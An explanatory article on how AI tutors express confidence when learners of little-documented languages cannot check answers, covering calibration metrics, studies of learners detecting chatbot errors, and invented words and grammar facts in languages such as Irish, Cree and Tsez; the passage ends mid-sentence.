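# How an AI teacher should express uncertainty when the learner cannot check its answers

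## What is calibrated uncertainty, and why does it matter more when the learner cannot check?

A source expresses calibrated uncertainty when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Statisticians first developed the idea for weather forecasts, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong but written as fluently as the correct ones.

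Suppose a learner wants to say "I know him" in a language with a few thousand speakers. No course exists, and the only dictionary is old and lists each verb in a single form. The learner asks a chatbot and gets a word, perhaps with a pronunciation guide. The word may be an attested form, which a reliable source records or a competent speaker confirms. It may also be a fabrication, a false statement that the model produces as if it were known, and the learner cannot tell which from the answer alone.

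Something similar happened in 2026 with Ojibwe, an Indigenous language of North America. *Ojibwe Chat* describes the case on Sunaŵi, a wiki on AI and endangered languages that grew out of a workshop that June. According to the page, a participant who had been watching Ojibwe video lessons looked for more material and found a public chatbot that offered translations. At the workshop, the group asked it for "I know him" and got a wrong verb. When they objected, the chatbot apologized and gave two alternatives just as confidently, but both were also wrong. The group knew the answers were wrong only because someone in the room could judge Ojibwe. The page doesn't identify the model version, so the exchange illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

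### Token-level and verbalized confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns these probabilities by predicting the next token across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that writing is labelled true or false. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can only produce something that looks like a date. A verb in a little-documented language can be partly predictable, because a regular prefix carries over from one verb to the next, while an irregular stem is about as arbitrary as a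 birthday.

Token-level confidence is computed from these probabilities. If a model builds a verb form from three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole form has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Multiplying always gives long answers low scores, so researchers often correct for length by taking a root. Here the cube root gives 0.71. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that such choices change the measured confidence. Token-level confidence reflects how expected the string is as a continuation, which is related to whether the answer is right but isn't the same thing. In a language with two competing spelling systems, for example, a correct form may split its probability between two spellings.

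Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, as a number or in words such as "probably". The model generates "I am 90% sure" token by token, like the rest of its answer, and the stated figure need not match the underlying token probabilities. Either can be well calibrated while the other is badly calibrated. The learner sees only the text. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even researchers often cannot get token probabilities from commercial models, so it prompts the models to state a percentage instead.

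### Ten questions about verbs

Take ten questions about verb forms. A model attaches 90% to every answer, and six of the ten are right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

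$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All ten answers fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The six right answers each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the four wrong ones each add (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and a mean of 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

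If the model had given the same ten answers 60% confidence each, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.24. This is a real improvement, since the learner would know to expect about four mistakes. But the learner still could not tell which answers were more likely to be wrong, because they would all carry the same number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE toward zero this way, by reporting its overall accuracy every time.

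The 60% model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ties count as half a win, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, whatever that confidence is.

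Two more models, with the same six answers right, show how the properties come apart:

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the first five, 85% on the other five | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

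The Brier score responds to both properties because, as *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes, it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. In the first row, the calibration part is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 and the refinement part is 0.24. Lowering the stated confidence to 60% removes the 0.09. Only separating right answers from wrong ones better can reduce the 0.24, and the third model reduces it to 0.20.

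The fourth model ranks its answers exactly as the third does, but with inflated numbers. A learner with an answer key would soon discover that this model's 85% answers are unreliable, and would adjust. A learner without one reads 85% as near certainty and has no chance to learn otherwise. This learner needs discrimination to know which forms to avoid, and also needs calibration because the percentages have to be accurate at face value from the first day.

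Published results can mislead in the same way. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 on four-option exam questions in 15 languages, taking the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The model answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely better than chance, against 52% in Spanish, and its AUROC was also worse in Yoruba, at 0.58 against 0.72. Yet its ECE was better in Yoruba, at 8% against 18%, as was its Brier score, at 0.19 against 0.22. A model that guesses and reports low confidence will score respectably on these last two measures. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate that guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time earns a Brier score of 0.1875. Anyone who claims that a model is "well calibrated" in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or annotated data for training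 models, should therefore also report its accuracy and AUROC in that language.

A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Its coverage is the share of questions it does answer. If the third model in the table withholds every answer below 50%, its coverage drops to half and its error rate on the remaining answers drops from 40% to 20%. The 60% model cannot reduce its error rate this way, because any threshold keeps all ten answers or none.

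*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why one must report coverage and error rate together. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives false answers to 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, so it would almost never mislead a learner. But it would also almost never help one, because it answers only about 5% of all questions correctly, against 72% for the second. Neither count settles which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

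Abstaining is simple for a model with no knowledge of a subject. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to every Māori question, but a model with some knowledge of Māori has to determine its confidence in each answer. A large model trained on only a little text in a small language has to do the same.

### What a learner who can check does

Someone learning Spanish from a chatbot also encounters plenty of Spanish elsewhere. If the chatbot gives a wrong verb form, a textbook or a friend will eventually contradict it. The learner then corrects the mistake and trusts the chatbot a little less on verbs.

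*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of trust with a betting game. Participants saw a simulated system's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. The game then revealed the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so prior knowledge didn't help. One group saw 60 answers with sensible confidence levels. Another saw ten such answers, then five confidently wrong ones, then 45 more with sensible confidence levels. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first, and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. The lasting loss of trust after five confident mistakes is bad for the system's makers, but it also protects users.

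That protection depends on learners seeing the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran conversations in which an AI adviser was right all four times or wrong all four times. In a fifth conversation, it argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. When participants had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record persuaded 67% of them and the one with the bad record persuaded 21%. When they had not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had told the advisers to argue assigned positions as persuasively as possible, on questions in subjects such as physics and logic, so the percentages don't transfer to a chatbot that invents a verb. Seeing the correct answers probably matters there too, since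 a bad record can't lower people's trust if they can't see it.

For the learner of the small language, all three steps fail, because the first failure causes the other two. The old dictionary may confirm a stem, but the learner cannot use it to find an error in an inflected form that it does not list. A learner who finds no error has nothing to correct and no reason to trust the chatbot less next time. Asking the model again is a poor substitute. In *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?* (2023), Nguyen and Anderson asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate five basic words such as "eye" and "water" into 1,419 language varieties. It got at least one of the five right in only 147 varieties. When they fed its translations back and asked for the English, it returned the intended meaning for at least one word in 608 varieties. A learner who ran the same test would often have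 thought a wrong word was confirmed.

The mistake may also last beyond the lesson. Jared Coleman, first author of the Sunaŵi wiki, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* that misinformation about an endangered language spreads easily "and people start saying things wrong". A learner's mistake is more likely to stick in a community where learners make up a good part of those using the language than in Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

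When a learner cannot check an AI teacher's answers, the confidence the teacher expresses is often the only way to tell which answers to trust more than others. If the teacher sounds equally sure of every answer, or surer than it should be, nothing later will correct the learner's misplaced trust.

### Questions in a language and questions about it

Most studies of calibration across languages ask questions *in* those languages. Zhou and colleagues used two such collections, the exam questions and a reading-comprehension test in 122 languages. A physics question in Yoruba tests whether the model can read Yoruba and knows physics. But learners usually ask in English, or another large language, *about* the small language they are learning, such as what the plural of a noun is or where the verb goes. Linguists call this a metalinguistic question.

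Even test sets whose names suggest otherwise tend to be of the first kind. The "language-specific" set that *MlingConf* (2024) built for five languages consists of questions about social, cultural and geographical facts. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) separately varied the language of the question, of the answer and of the model's check on its own answer. This design was finer than those of earlier studies, but the questions came from the same set and from exams.

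Research on metalinguistic questions has mostly not measured models' confidence. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned a typological atlas covering 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions on features such as word order and plural marking. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, got 37% right and did no better than always choosing each feature's most common value. Accuracy was lower for languages with less presence online. The study measured accuracy and F1, a related measure, but not confidence. Its results therefore show that a model of that generation was often wrong about small languages, but not whether it gave any sign that it might be wrong.

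*Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) examined small models built solely to inflect words and found them well calibrated overall, plausibly because a given verb and tense usually allow only one answer. Calibration was poor when there was very little training data. For Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples, a model's chosen inflection was on average only about 1.2 times as probable as producing no word at all. These findings may not apply to chatbots, whose probabilities come from a very different kind of training.

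Findings from the first kind of question may not carry over to the second. Llama 3's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones on Yoruba exam questions, perhaps partly because it has trouble reading Yoruba. An English question about a Yoruba verb removes that difficulty, but the model may have seen the verb only a few times or never, and the English sentences around its answer will be as fluent as usual.

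## Can learners catch an AI teacher's mistakes?

A learner with a textbook and a search engine can check what a chatbot teaches. Researchers have measured how often learners catch chatbots' errors in statistics, economics, physics and maths, but apparently never in a small language. Most of the people they tested had better means of checking than someone learning such a language with one old dictionary.

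### Errors missed with a textbook at hand

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for an online introduction to statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a release from the first author's university, describes the set-up. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or search the web. A button under every answer let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports. Even so, participants had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

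Participants who were shown errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who were shown none. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random and had to estimate the effect of the errors statistically. Still, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but judging by their practice scores, most did not notice. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' belief in their own ability.

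Part of the problem was how people decided what to check. Some looked an answer up only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works for an expert, but a novice has little knowledge for an answer to conflict with, and may accept a wrong answer because it agrees with a false belief. Others, especially those new to the topic, trusted the chatbot over their own judgment and accepted its answers without checking. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

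The errors affected some learners more than others. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell furthest among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Li suggests in Stevens News that teachers might keep such chatbots away from students until they have learned the basics, but a learner whose only teacher is the chatbot cannot follow that advice.

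Students can miss an error even when their task is to look for one. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen (2025) studied 211 second-year students at a UK business school who had to evaluate an AI-generated answer for marks. Only 20% identified what was wrong with it. Students with strong academic records, good writing skills and a sceptical attitude to AI did better, while skill at applying memorized knowledge helped less. *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, their article for Innovation News Network, adds that the answer came from ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023 and that students were told to judge its econometrics and ignore its style. The 20% figure rests on a single answer, so it reflects how hard that error was to spot. The students later received solutions and feedback, and by the final exam those who had missed the error did as well as those who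 had caught it.

### Learners who caught most errors

Much younger learners did far better in *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, a study by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues. At a primary school in England, 77 pupils aged roughly 7 to 11 heard a humanoid robot called Pepper answer maths questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers in each session were wrong. Pupils recognized 72% of the wrong answers as wrong and 76.5% of the right ones as right. When they had solved the problem correctly themselves, they recognized 81% of the wrong answers.

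The procedure made the robot's mistakes easier to catch. Each pupil wrote down an answer before the robot spoke, and so could compare the two. The counts in the paper imply that even pupils who had not solved the problem correctly rejected about 64% of the robot's wrong answers, perhaps often just because those answers differed from their own. The robot also apologized after each mistake and read out the correct answer, so pupils soon learned that it was often wrong. The questions came from the Year 3 curriculum, which the older pupils had already finished.

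University students were also good at catching a recent model's mistakes. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four answers that GPT-5.1 had given to multiple-choice questions on mechanics and electromagnetism. Two of the answers were wrong, and 94.7% of the students rejected one and 89.5% rejected the other. The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so they were more often too suspicious than too trusting.

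All 38 students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. The survey had also asked how confident they were at detecting AI errors, which would have made them more alert to mistakes. Students who used AI more frequently tended to judge the four answers less accurately (rank correlation −0.36, where 0 means no relationship). This is weak evidence that heavy use makes people careless, because there were so few students and answers, and because weaker students may use AI more.

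### Judging answers in an unfamiliar subject

Some errors are much easier for learners to see than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a 2025 study of AI feedback on statistics exams, sorts errors by likely effect on the student. If the feedback rejects "0.30€" because the expected answer was "30 cents", most students will see that they were right. But the AI also confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. According to the study, fluent explanations of this kind "silently" introduce wrong concepts. An invented verb ending is closer to this second kind of error, since nothing about it looks odd to a beginner.

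In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) compared how students judged answers on familiar and unfamiliar topics. They gave 102 physics students three questions, each with four answers, and said that ChatGPT had written every answer. The researchers had actually written one correct answer to each question, and the other three, from ChatGPT, were all wrong, incomplete or misleading. The students had studied rolling motion and waves, and on those questions they rated the correct answer well above the others. The difference was larger among students who thought they knew the topic better.

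The third question, which was new to most of the students, asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass after someone stirs the water. They rated one wrong answer, about buoyancy, nearly as accurate as the correct one and just as well written. This time, students who expected to do well were hardly better than the others at telling the answers apart. Across all three questions, students tended to rate well-written answers as more accurate.

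*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the closest test of people who cannot check an AI's answers. High-school graduates judged AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The five groups of 25 differed in what they were shown with each answer.

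The group that saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Its judgments were correct 53.8% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied sharply with prior knowledge. Participants who said they knew the solution immediately judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve the problem and 47.4% for those who thought they might solve it with more time.

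Chatbots usually explain their answers, which might help a learner find mistakes. When the AI argued that its answer was correct, participants accepted more of the right answers (74%) but also slightly more of the wrong ones (58%). When it gave arguments both for and against its answer, they accepted 67.7% of the right ones and 46.9% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues recommended only this second format, because no other improved both figures clearly enough. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance.

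### When wrong feedback did no harm

In at least one experiment, learners improved even when all the AI's feedback was flawed. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered trial, one with a plan fixed in advance, in which 252 learners worked on twelve maths problems. The researchers randomly assigned learners to receive no feedback or AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. They measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

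Learners given only correct feedback and learners given only wrong feedback both improved, and both gained more than learners given no feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant gain. Learners who received more wrong feedback rated it as less accurate, and those who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those who received none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and learned by thinking harder about them. Prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how much people learned, but learners who knew more were better at recognizing wrong feedback.

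This result is compatible with the harm in the statistics course if the effect of errors depends on whether learners notice them. Learners can check a suspect step in a maths solution by reworking it, but they can't work out an irregular verb's stem by thinking about it longer. The half-wrong condition, the one in which feedback brought no clear benefit, is also the most like a chatbot that knows some of a small language. The trial does not establish that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, but it gives no reason to expect learners to benefit from errors they cannot identify.

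### What this implies for a small language

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language learners can detect errors in an AI's explanations. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, argue that learners, and often their teachers, will struggle to detect them. In one of their examples, a learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form or may have misunderstood the context, and feedback that assumes the wrong cause can reinforce the misunderstanding. Their argument draws on research into teaching and on early tests of AI models, but includes no data from learners.

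Applying the results from statistics and physics to a small language is therefore an inference. Not having a textbook may matter less than it seems, because most participants in the statistics course failed to catch errors even with one at hand. Lack of prior knowledge probably matters more. The schoolchildren could work out their own answers and the engineering students had studied the subject, but a beginner asking for an unknown verb form has neither advantage. The closest match to that beginner is the group that could not solve the exam problems, which did about as well as chance.

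Suppose a chatbot gives a learner ten verb forms and six are right. If the learner accepted right and wrong forms at the same rates as the answer-only group in Palod and colleagues' experiment, about 63% of the accepted forms would be right, barely more than the 60% in the original ten. At the engineering students' rates, about 94% would be right. These rates come from other subjects, so they can only illustrate the difference that knowledge makes.

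A learner who has picked up some of the grammar should catch more mistakes than a beginner. If every plural so far has ended in the same sound, a plural with a different ending will stand out. But judging by that pattern alone, the learner would also reject a real irregular plural and accept an invented regular one.

General suspicion can't replace this knowledge, because a learner who distrusts every form equally will reject right ones along with wrong ones. Suspicion did help some learners in the statistics course, who could look an answer up or reason about it. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) found that pupils asked for more hints after a warning that their maths tutor might make mistakes. Someone learning a small language would get those extra hints from the same chatbot. In a follow-up, *Supporting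 Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed.

Missing an AI teacher's errors also does more harm when it makes them often. In a UK trial of maths tutoring, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors found factual errors in only five of the 3,617 messages drafted by the AI model LearnLM. One of the five contained a stray word in Chinese characters, which any pupil would have noticed. Even a pupil who caught none of the errors would rarely learn anything false. In Arčon and colleagues' test on the world's languages, however, even the best model got most of the questions wrong. Newer models may do better, but a learner who cannot spot errors would pick up many of them from a model with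 a similar error rate.

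## What do models invent about little-documented languages?

A chatbot may invent a word in a small language, describe a rule that the language lacks, or split a real word into parts and mislabel one of them. Researchers have counted each kind of error, but with different models and languages, so the counts don't show which kind is most common. Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Even a beginner may notice a made-up word that breaks the spelling rules, but one that follows them looks like any other new word.

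### Invented words

Irish has good dictionaries and a national terminology database, so a researcher can establish that a word does not exist. That is much harder in a language with one old dictionary. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT translate an article on wind energy, another on computer processors and a TED talk on synthetic life from English into Irish. The texts came to about 24,000 tokens. The researchers found 73 verbs and nouns that do not exist in Irish. The larger model, GPT-4, produced 21 of them, or 0.86 per 1,000 tokens. The smaller one, which the paper calls Mini, produced 52, or 2.14 per 1,000. The models also made up some adverbs and adjectives, which the count leaves out.

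One of the invented verbs is *shraitheamar*, which GPT-4 used for "sequenced" in the English text "When we first sequenced this genome". It treated the noun *sraith*, which means "series" or "sequence", as a verb stem. Irish verbs soften their first consonant in the past tense, usually spelled with an added *h*, so *sraith* became *shraith*. The model then added *-eamar*, the past-tense ending for "we" after a stem of this type. The result would be correct if Irish had a verb *sraith*, but it doesn't.

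A learner who checked this word with limited materials would probably become more confident in it. A dictionary would confirm that *sraith* has to do with sequences, and a grammar table would confirm both the softened consonant and the ending. To discover the problem, the learner would need a full list of Irish verbs or someone who knows the language well.

Other inventions in the study range from convincing to obviously wrong. For "windmill", Mini wrote *gaothmhoill*, which joins the word for "wind" to *moill*, a word that resembles the English "mill" but means "delay". It also softens *moill* to *mhoill*, as an Irish compound should. For "tends", GPT-4 put an Irish ending on the English verb and got *tendeann*. Mini translated "you know" as *aknowimid*, which a learner has a fair chance of catching because the Irish alphabet has no *k*.

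Castilho and colleagues judged whether each invented word followed the rules of Irish word formation. They counted 15 of GPT-4's 21 inventions as well formed (71%), and 21 of Mini's 52 (40%). The larger model thus produced far fewer badly formed words than the smaller one (6 against 31), but not many fewer well-formed ones (15 against 21). Two models and 73 words give only a hint, but if the pattern holds more widely, improving a model mainly removes errors that a learner could have noticed, and the remaining errors are harder to catch.

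The model may also change during a lesson. At the time of the study, ChatGPT switched users from the larger model to Mini once they sent more than 50 messages in three hours. A learner who passed that limit while practising Irish could have gone from seeing one invented word in about 1,150 tokens to one in about 470.

The study's design encouraged models to invent words. In a pilot, they invented none when translating general news articles, so the researchers chose technical texts full of terms such as "nacelle" and "eukaryotes". They also told the models to translate everything except names and to reply with only the translation. If a model left a word in English, they sent the text back and asked it to translate that word too. A model without an Irish word for "sequenced" was therefore not allowed to say so. The rates of invention may be higher than in an ordinary conversation, where a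 model can express doubt, although a learner who asks for "just the translation" imposes much the same condition as the study.

Castilho and colleagues also planned to test Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, but dropped both because they added long comments and often refused to translate. That made them useless for a study of invented words, but a refusal might have served a learner better than an invented word like *gaothmhoill*. The researchers do not report whether the systems refused to translate the difficult words in particular.

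The clean result on general news is reassuring for Irish, but much less so for smaller languages. In a language with few books, ordinary words may be as rare in the available text as "genome" is in Irish. GPT-3, an older model, failed on words as basic as "eye" and "water" in most of the language varieties that Nguyen and Anderson tested.

Invented forms in a less documented language can also be cruder. ALTLab's *AI* (2024), an analysis from a language technology group at the University of Alberta, examines some faulty sentences in Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. Cree verbs mark their subject with prefixes and endings. One sentence uses *nimîcisow*, which combines a prefix meaning "I" with an ending for "he" or "she"; the correct form is *nimîcison*. Even the corrected verb does not have the meaning the sentence seems to need. Another sentence uses a separate pronoun for "I" where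 Cree would mark the subject on the verb. Yet several of the nouns are real, including *nâpêw*, "man". A beginner who found *nâpêw* in a dictionary might trust the rest of the sentence more.

### False facts about grammar

Learners also ask how a language works, for example whether it has a plural ending. The widest check on what models know about this is the multiple-choice test by Arčon and colleagues, based on the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, which records up to 192 features for each language. One question is whether a language has one word for "hand" and "arm" or two. Another is how large its consonant set is, with five options from small to large.

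GPT-4o scored 36.7%, compared with 23.4% for random guessing. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, scored 26.5% and 24.6%, barely above chance. All three would have done better by always choosing the value most common among the world's languages, which would have scored 53.9% and requires no knowledge of the particular language.

A model that gave the most common value whenever it was unsure would have done at least as well as that person. Arčon and colleagues do not establish what the models fell back on instead, but it may have been English. A language's similarity to English ranked third, for all three models, among the eight properties that the researchers used to predict accuracy. A model that describes an unfamiliar language as if it were built like English would be right more often about languages that resemble English.

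Scores varied widely between languages. The atlas has at least 95 features for each of 100 languages, enough to compare their individual scores. GPT-4o got 70.2% right for modern Hebrew and 25.4% for Maricopa, an Indigenous language of Arizona. The Maricopa score is close to the average for guessing. Even for English, GPT-4o got only 69.8% right, which suggests that some of the questions are hard for reasons other than missing data. For instance, the boundary between a "moderately large" and a "large" set of consonants is a convention of the atlas. The gap of about 45 points between Hebrew and Maricopa is therefore more informative than either score alone.

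Maricopa is more typical than Hebrew. Arčon and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 of the languages into six classes by digital presence, with 2,191 in the lowest class and only seven in the highest. Among the 100 well-described languages, GPT-4o tended to be more accurate on those in higher classes (rank correlation 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). The number of articles in a language's Wikipedia was the best single predictor of accuracy.

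The models also did worse on some topics than on others. GPT-4o came within 3% of the score for always choosing the most common value on nominal categories, which include plurals and grammatical gender. It fell 47% short of that score on the structure of noun phrases and 59% short on sign languages. Questions about sounds were among the worst for every model. These results give a learner little reason to expect good answers about pronunciation after getting several good answers about plurals.

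Each question ended with an instruction to answer with only one of the options, without explanation. As with the Irish translations, a model could not say that it did not know, so the scores do not show how many of its wrong answers it would have withheld if allowed. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. The difference between languages may last longer, because building a newer model does not increase the amount of writing about Maricopa.

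Models can also make up things about the people who speak a language. Jacqueline Brixey, a computer scientist who built a chatbot for Choctaw, an Indigenous language of the southern United States, told Smithsonian magazine that ChatGPT wrote ungrammatical Choctaw and made up stories that it presented as the tribe's own. Her account includes no figures, but she can judge both the language and the stories, which a learner using folktales as reading practice usually can't do.

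### Invented labels for parts of words

A curious learner will ask what each part of a long word means. Linguists answer with glosses, short labels written under the pieces of a word. In Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, the word *ragäλin* occurs in a sentence that means "Who licked the butter out of it?" The gloss divides the word into four pieces: a prefix that agrees with "butter", the verb "lick", a marker for questions and a marker for reported speech.

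Glossing takes linguists a long time, and researchers have built models to do it. *CWoMP* (Alper, Rice and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of one such model, GlossLM, in seven languages. It counted "illegal" labels, meaning labels that never occurred in the training data for that language.

| Language | Glossed sentences in training | Illegal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% |
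| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.31% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% |

The rate of illegal labels across all predictions was 4.27%. Arapaho supplied about three quarters of the test sentences, so that figure mostly describes Arapaho. If each language counts equally, the average is 9.6%. The rate for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, differs greatly from the rest. Among the other six languages, the amount of training data explains little of the variation. Arapaho had about 19 times as many training sentences as Nyangbo, yet its rate of illegal labels was about ten times as high.

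An illegal label can be correct. GlossLM correctly labelled a Gitksan word "police", although that label wasn't in its Gitksan training data. The word is a loan from English, and the model also had an English translation of the sentence. But in a Tsez sentence that means "I can", it labelled the verb "unable" when the correct gloss was "understand".

The high rate for Gitksan also seems partly due to the test itself. In an average Gitksan test sentence, about 45% of the word parts had not appeared in training, so a model that kept to familiar labels would have got nearly all of these wrong. Restricting a model to known forms prevents invention, but it can lead the model to choose the wrong known form. For example, Alper and colleagues' own system, restricted in this way, labelled the Tsez word for "rough" as "living".

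Some of the invented labels differed only slightly from real ones. Tsez has a past tense for events that the speaker did not witness, abbreviated in the training data as PST.UNW. GlossLM sometimes wrote PST.UW instead. A linguist who works on Tsez would correct this as a slip, but a learner might take it for another tense and try to work out how it differs from the others.

GlossLM does one specialized job, so its error rates do not carry over to a chatbot. The Gitksan result is still relevant because the model had to explain words with very few examples to learn from. GlossLM kept producing labels in the usual format, and a reader could not tell from the format which labels had appeared in those examples.

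### Questions about things that do not exist

Learners mishear words and guess at rules, so they will sometimes ask about words or rules that the language does not have. A good teacher would tell them so. The available tests of whether models do this are in English, the language in which models have the most text to rely on.

Vitevitch (2025), in *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*, asked ChatGPT to define English words that have gone out of use, such as "upknocking", the nineteenth-century job of waking people for work. Lynch (2025) reports the results in *Researcher talks nonsense to ChatGPT to understand how it processes language*, a release from Vitevitch's university. ChatGPT defined 36 of the 52 words correctly and said it did not recognize 11. It gave the meaning of a word from another language for three and made up definitions for the other two.

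ChatGPT did fairly well on this test of extinct English words. It answered 79% of the questions, and 88% of those answers were right. Of the 16 words it could not define correctly, it acknowledged that it could not define 11. But extinct English words may still appear in old novels and lists of curious words, so many of them were probably in ChatGPT's training data. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often it would acknowledge that it could not define a Gitksan word.

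The three definitions from other languages are a warning for learners of small languages, many of which have a larger relative or neighbour. In another part of the study, Vitevitch gave ChatGPT Spanish words and asked for similar-sounding words. It tended to answer in Spanish unless the request specified English. A chatbot that lacks a word in a small language might similarly give the learner a real word from a larger one.

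Vitevitch also asked ChatGPT to coin new English words, which it did well. One was "stumblop", meaning to trip over one's own feet. This doesn't mislead the user, who asked for a new word and knows enough English to recognize one. The Irish *gaothmhoill* joins two existing words in much the same way, but it was presented as a translation rather than a new word.

*LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 would accept grammatical constructions that do not exist. A construction is a pattern of form and meaning, such as the passive. Dunn and Eida made up five technical-sounding names, such as the "Alternate Application construction" and the "Pristine Exemplar construction". Each prompt gave one of these names with an example sentence, then asked which three of six more sentences were instances of the construction. All the sentences in a prompt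 belonged to one ordinary construction, so nothing distinguished any three from the others.

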